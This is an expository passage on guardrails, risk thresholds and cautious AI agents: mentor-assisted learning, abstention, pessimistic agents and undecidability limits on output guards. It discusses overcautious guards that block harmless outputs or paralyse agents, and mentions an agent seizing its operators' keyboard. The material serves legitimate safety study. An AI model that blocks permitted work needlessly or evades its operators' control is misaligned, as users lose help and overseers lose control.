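That is a principled number, but a guardrail could hardly use it, because it would allow a message with a 49 per cent chance of misleading the customer. Designers also need a principled number less than moral philosophers do, because they can set C according to how much harm a violation would do, as an engineer sets the load limit of a lift.

Barrington (2022) argues in *Deontological decision theory* that it is hard to build a theory that lets benefits justify small risks but not large ones. If some benefit outweighs a small risk, a larger benefit should seemingly outweigh a larger risk. A guardrail avoids this difficulty by ignoring benefits, but at C = 0.05 it lets an agent take a 4 per cent risk of deceiving a customer to earn one cent. Below the threshold, the agent needs some other reason to avoid harm.

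An infinite penalty for violations would not remove the need for a threshold. Martin Smith's *How to Model Lexical Priority* describes a patient who will die without treatment. Three medicines cure the disease but cause a fatal reaction with probabilities 0.2, 0.01 and 0.00000001. The third is clearly the right choice, but any positive probability times an infinite loss is an infinite loss, so all three come out equally bad. A guardrail with a tiny threshold C could do worse. At C = 0.000000001, it would block all three medicines and the patient would die.

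Martin Smith's remedy includes ignoring *de minimis* risks, which are too small to matter to a decision. The cut-offs α and β do something similar for models. *Against the de minimis principle* objects that such a rule either ignores risks that nobody should ignore, such as the sure death of a person, or is unusable by people with limited time and information. The rule could ignore a certain death if someone divided it into a million possible moments, each with a probability of one in a million. The shop's α cut-off had the same weakness, since splitting M3 into ten variants removed all of them from the plausible set.

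### Limits on the total risk

An obvious reply to Huemer is to limit the total risk of a whole sequence of acts. He tests this on criminal trials. Suppose the total risk of punishing at least one innocent person may not exceed 5 per cent, and a court convicts only when the probability of innocence is below a thousandth of that, or one in 20,000. The total can still pass 5 per cent after a little over a thousand convictions, so any large society would have to stop punishing people.

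The same arithmetic applies to an agent. To keep the total risk over a million messages at 5 per cent, the shop could allow each message a risk of about one in 20 million. If it doesn't know how many messages there will be, it can allow the nth message a risk of 0.05 / (n(n + 1)), because these risks never add up to more than 0.05. The limit for the thousandth message is already about one in 20 million. No model of customers is that accurate, so in practice the agent would stop sending messages.

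It is also unclear whose acts should count. Huemer points out that if each jury counts only its own verdicts, one jury may convict at 95 per cent certainty while another needs 99 because of an earlier case. If juries count one another's verdicts, the standard of proof rises with every trial anywhere. The same problem arises when an AI system runs in many copies. If ten copies of the shop's assistant each have their own 5 per cent budget and their risks are independent, the chance of at least one violation can reach about 40 per cent. If the copies share one budget, each may do only about a tenth as much.

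A limit on the risk to each individual seems more natural, and it lets a large system keep operating. Huemer gives a counterexample in which the limit is 10 per cent and a soldier can end a war in either of two ways. He could shoot one man who has a 10.1 per cent chance of being an innocent civilian, which the rule forbids. Or he could have a computer choose one of ten enemy cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people. The rule permits this because no individual's risk is above 10 per cent. A limit per customer is still useful to a shop, but only when combined with some limit on the number of people harmed.

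Others narrow the prohibition to what the agent intends, following the *doctrine of double effect*, which treats intended harm more strictly than foreseen harm. Zero tolerance might then be workable, because people seem to know their own intentions. Huemer replies that nobody is entirely certain of them. He also imagines a pilot who bombs a city to frighten the enemy into surrendering, and who says he didn't care whether the inhabitants were innocent. Under the narrow reading, the pilot did nothing wrong, and neither would a shop assistant that writes "Only two left" to raise sales without caring what customers believe.

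### Comparing an action with doing nothing

The guardrail could count only the harm that an action adds. For each model, it would subtract the probability of harm if the agent does nothing from the probability if it acts, and block the action if the largest difference exceeds C. Doing nothing has a difference of 0, so the agent always has at least one permitted action. Suppose a customer asks whether her late parcel will come today, and the harm is that she holds a false belief. M1 gives this a probability of 0.90 without a reply and 0.02 after the reply "It will come on Friday", while M3 gives 0.95 and 0.10. The reply reduces the risk under both models, so the guardrail allows it.

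The increase in the probability of harm has to be calculated within each model before taking the maximum across models. Suppose one model gives harm a probability of 0.3 if the agent acts and 0.1 if it doesn't, and another gives 0.5 and 0.6. Comparing the highest probability with the action (0.5) to the highest without it (0.6) makes the action look like an improvement, even though it raises the probability of harm by 0.2 under the first model.

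This reply removes complete paralysis but leaves most of the caution. A plausible model in which a new kind of message misleads people will usually also predict that silence is safer, so the guardrail still blocks the message. The comparison can also allow too much. If the shop has promised fifteen deliveries and has only ten items, the agent will break at least one promise whatever it does. If H is 1 when any promise is broken, breaking all fifteen counts as no worse than breaking only the ones it can't keep.

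### Asking for help

Cohen and Hutter's agent escapes paralysis by letting its mentor act when every plan has a worst-case value of 0. Plaut and colleagues studied how much help an agent needs, without using a posterior over models. In their 2024 paper, each round's payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, so the product of all the payoffs is the probability of avoiding catastrophe for the whole run. The agent never sees these payoffs and learns only what the mentor does in the situations where it asks for help.

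The impossibility result is that an agent that rarely asks is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, because small risks add up. The proof represents situations as points on a line from 0 to 1 and divides the line into equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky. Knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help the agent choose in the next.

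Suppose a run has a million rounds on a line divided into 10,000 sections, and the risk changes along the line at a rate of 1. A wrong action then has, on average, a 0.000025 chance of causing a catastrophe. An agent that asks 1,000 questions learns the safe action in at most 1,000 sections and has to guess in the others, so it is wrong in about 450,000 rounds. Its chance of finishing the run without a catastrophe is about e^(−11.25), or one in 77,000, while a mentor who always knows the safe action is certain to do so.

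Two assumptions make a better result possible. The first is *local generalization*, which means that an action the mentor considers right in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. If a doctor's decision about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray is safe, the same decision is probably safe for a 3.1 mm spot. The second is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. One version requires the class to have a finite *VC dimension*, which is the largest number of situations for which the class contains every possible combination of answers. It also requires that the situations not be too concentrated on cases chosen by an adversary.

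The agent then follows an ordinary learning algorithm but asks the mentor whenever its situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor took the proposed action. The learning algorithm keeps mistakes rare, and asking in unfamiliar situations limits the harm from each mistake. The agent asks at smaller distances when the planned run is longer. As the run gets longer, the total risk beyond the mentor's own goes to 0, not just the average risk per step. Within the model, this answers the objection that small permitted risks add up.

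The rates depend heavily on n, the number of dimensions in which situations can differ. The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues has a different bound, which requires fewer questions but lets the risk fall a little more slowly. For a million rounds, leaving out constants and logarithms, the bounds are on these scales:

| Bound | n | Total risk beyond the mentor's | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1 | 0.01 | 100,000 |
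| 2025 | 1 | 0.03 | 32,000 |
| 2024 | 10 | 0.52 | 720,000 |
| 2025 | 10 | 0.53 | 530,000 |

With ten dimensions, the bounds guarantee almost nothing at this length. The 2024 risk bound would reach a scale of 0.01 only after about 10⁴² rounds. These are worst-case bounds, and a real agent may need far less help, like the travel-agency imitator, which asked for help about 4 per cent of the time. But a description of a customer, a patient or a road has many more than ten dimensions, so the guarantee depends on finding a much simpler description that still captures which situations carry similar risk.

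The guarantee is also relative to the mentor. An agent that is nearly as safe as a careless mentor is careless.

### Staying with familiar situations

A mentor may not always be available to answer. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) replaces the mentor with the option of doing nothing. In each round, the agent either abstains, for a reward of 0, or follows a policy it already has. The policy earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. It works well in the most familiar situation, and its reward can change only gradually as situations become less familiar.

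Suppose the reward is 0.5 in the most familiar situation and can fall by at most 0.1 for each unit of distance from it. The policy is certain to do no harm up to a distance of 5. At a distance of 8 it may lose 0.3, which the agent can make up for later, but at 1,000 it may lose 99.5. Liaw and Plaut's algorithm therefore experiments only within a trusted region, which is larger for longer runs, and stops acting where the evidence shows harm. If the situations are independent draws from a fixed distribution, its average loss compared with the best possible choices goes to 0 as runs get longer.

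They also prove that caution can't always succeed. Suppose a run has 1,000 rounds, every situation is at a distance of 1,000, and the policy either always earns 1 or always loses 99. Abstaining gives the agent no information about which is true. An agent that never acts gives up 1,000 if the policy is good, and an agent that tries it once loses 99 if the policy is bad. In the proof, the distance grows with the length of the run, so the loss from a single trial grows in proportion, and no algorithm can guarantee that the average loss goes to 0.

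The approach assumes that doing nothing is safe. That is reasonable for a shop's sales messages, but not for Martin Smith's patient or a car on a motorway. Liaw and Plaut's guarantee also weakens exponentially with the number of dimensions, and they consider it most meaningful when there are few. An agent that keeps to familiar situations also gives up much of what people want from a capable AI system, which is help with problems nobody has solved before.

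### False alarms that data cannot remove

More evidence should make a cautious agent less cautious, and for some predictions of harm it does so quickly. Suppose a model with a posterior of 0.05 predicts that parcel notices mislead 70 per cent of customers, while the other models predict 2 per cent. If the shop interviews four customers and none was misled, the model's posterior falls below a cut-off of α = 0.0005. If the model had predicted harm in 6 per cent of cases and the others in 0.1 per cent, the shop would need 77 such interviews.

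Data can't refute a model's prediction that an act is dangerous if nobody has tried the act. In the example of the irreversible first move, which Plaut and colleagues call the "Heaven or Hell" problem, the agent can only find out where a move leads by making it. A mentor can settle the question by performing the act, and a simulator can settle it if it models the relevant danger correctly.

Alarms about harms that leave no trace, such as false beliefs, are just as persistent. Interviewing customers helps only if the models that disagree about the harm predict different answers. A third group of alarms concerns future harms. A model that predicts a disaster next January can't lose credibility before then, and after January another model can predict a disaster at a later date.

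These permanent alarms are hard to separate from the caution that makes the method safe. When a better forecaster takes over the posterior, the strict twin keeps the prohibition in force because no evidence can count against the twin. If the message is harmless, the twin causes a permanent false alarm. Designers can choose which twins to include and how much weight to give them, but they must judge in advance which dangers are realistic.

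In the post announcing Cohen and Hutter's agent, Cohen wrote, "It is not clear to me how useful the agent would be" at a level of pessimism where people could be confident of its safety. He expected a more pessimistic agent to need more observations before it started acting. He also thought the β needed to stop the agent from seizing its operators' keyboard would be much lower than the β the theorem requires for an event such as everyone's death.

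Rohin Shah, who summarised the work for the *Alignment Newsletter*, agreed with the basic idea. He thought people underrate the point that, in some sense, avoiding an existential catastrophe only requires AI systems not to do drastic things in new situations. But he compared pessimism with impact measures, which penalise an agent for changing the world too much, and thought similar criticisms applied. He doubted that any method that ignores what people value could both rule out every catastrophe and be "sufficiently useful to replace other AI techniques". He still considered pessimism worth studying at less extreme settings.

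### Policies that no program can decide

Even with unlimited data, a guard that blocks every forbidden output can still block harmless ones. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (November 2026), Amer, Kinczel and Long studied guards that read a language model's output and either block it or let it through. They define a policy as a set of forbidden texts. They proved that if the model could produce any finite text, a guard that blocks every forbidden text and passes every permitted one exists only if some algorithm can decide, for every text, whether the policy forbids it. If there is no such algorithm, every guard that blocks all the forbidden texts also blocks infinitely many permitted ones.

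The second part follows from the first. Suppose a guard blocked every forbidden text and only finitely many permitted ones. Listing those permitted texts as exceptions would produce a guard that decides the policy, which is impossible.

A typical undecidable policy forbids programs that would delete a user's files. A program might do a calculation and then delete the files. It is harmful exactly when the calculation ends, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every calculation. A guard that never misses a harmful program must therefore block some harmless ones whose calculations run forever.

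The theorem concerns how many texts a guard misjudges, so it sets no minimum on how often errors occur in use. Amer and colleagues prove that, for any distribution of outputs and any error rate above zero, some guard catches every prohibited output and wrongly blocks permitted ones less often than that rate. A finite list of texts accounts for nearly all the outputs people will see, so the guard can allow the permitted texts on the list and block everything else. However, if the policy is undecidable, no single algorithm can build such a guard from every possible list.

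The theorem also doesn't apply to every system. If outputs have a maximum length, the number of possible texts is finite and a perfect guard exists in principle, although finding it may be impractical. A list of banned phrases is decidable, as is a rule about what a program does in its first thousand steps. Amer and colleagues prove a version for harmful instructions, but it assumes a recipient who carries out every program exactly, with unlimited time and memory. It doesn't show that the shop's rule about false beliefs is undecidable. The problem with that rule is that nobody can observe beliefs.

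A guard with a low average error rate can still carry a serious risk if some users are looking for its mistakes. Suppose one request in 10,000 comes from an attacker, one attack in ten succeeds, and each success costs at least $1 million. The expected loss is then at least $10 per request, however well the guard handles everyone else.

Watching actions is easier than judging texts in advance. If designers can list the forbidden actions, a monitor that sees every action and can stop it can block exactly those. For example, a bank can stop a transfer when an agent requests it, without predicting from the agent's program whether it will ever make the request. This doesn't work when the harm is in what a text says, because the monitor must then judge the text before delivering it.

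Amer and colleagues also object to treating a blocked output as a harmless mistake, because the output may have been a warning, a remedy, or a criticism of the policy itself. If a shop's guardrail blocked "We made an error in yesterday's message," customers would keep the false beliefs the guardrail was supposed to prevent.

### Competing with less cautious systems

A cautious agent has to compete with agents that take more risks, and its caution can require a lot of computation. The 2024 algorithm for asking for help keeps a weight for every policy in a large finite list, and its running time grows with the length of that list. With one dimension, a million rounds and a VC dimension of 3, the list can contain up to about 7 × 10¹⁶ policies. Ensembles need far less computation but lack the guarantee.

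Human time is harder to reduce. A hundred thousand questions at one minute each take about 1,670 hours, or most of a working year for one person. Liaw and Plaut study agents without mentors partly because giving every deployed system a human supervisor may become impractical as the number of systems grows. Blocked actions also reduce performance even when nobody reviews them, because the customer doesn't get an answer.

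Caution can improve performance. The safety filter that halved a simulated robot arm's failures also raised its success rate, because dropping the top block was both the harm to be prevented and a failure of the task. A company has good reason to adopt that sort of caution. In the shop, though, a misleading message may increase sales while most of the harm falls on customers who never find out, so a shop that blocks such messages loses money to a competitor that sends them.

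Competition also limits how much protection one cautious developer can provide. Suppose five developers each have an independent 2 per cent chance per year of causing a disaster that affects everyone. The chance of at least one disaster per year is about 9.6 per cent. If one developer cuts its risk to 0, the total falls only to 7.8 per cent, and by less if customers move to the other four, which then take on more work.

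These costs are easiest to justify where a single error is very expensive. If blocking an action costs c on average and a violation costs D, blocking is worthwhile when the probability of harm exceeds c/D. For a shop that loses $2 by holding back a message and $20 by misleading a customer, the break-even probability is 0.10. For a surgical robot that loses $100 by pausing and would cause a $10 million loss by cutting an artery, it is one in 100,000. Huemer would go further and replace absolute rules with finite weights, so that a large enough benefit could justify a violation. Designers can instead use the weights only once, when they choose C, and then give the agent an absolute rule that it cannot reconsider when it sees something to gain.

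High-stakes work often has a suitable mentor. Plaut and colleagues give the examples of a doctor who oversees AI surgeons and a backup driver in an autonomous vehicle, who can practically be asked for occasional help. An AI surgeon can ask many questions and still be useful because the human surgeon is in the operating theatre anyway, but an AI shop assistant that asked as many would be pointless. Where no nearly always safe mentor exists, Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid the application. A single company that follows this advice may leave the market to others.

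A legal requirement on all competitors would remove that disadvantage if someone can check compliance. Amer and colleagues recommend against requiring that a system never produce outputs with a given meaning or effect, because inspecting outputs can't enforce such a rule exactly. They recommend that the requirement state a tolerated error rate, the kind of use and attacker it applies to, and who reviews the cases the guard gets wrong. They also ask anyone who proposes a restriction to assess the harm done by what it blocks.
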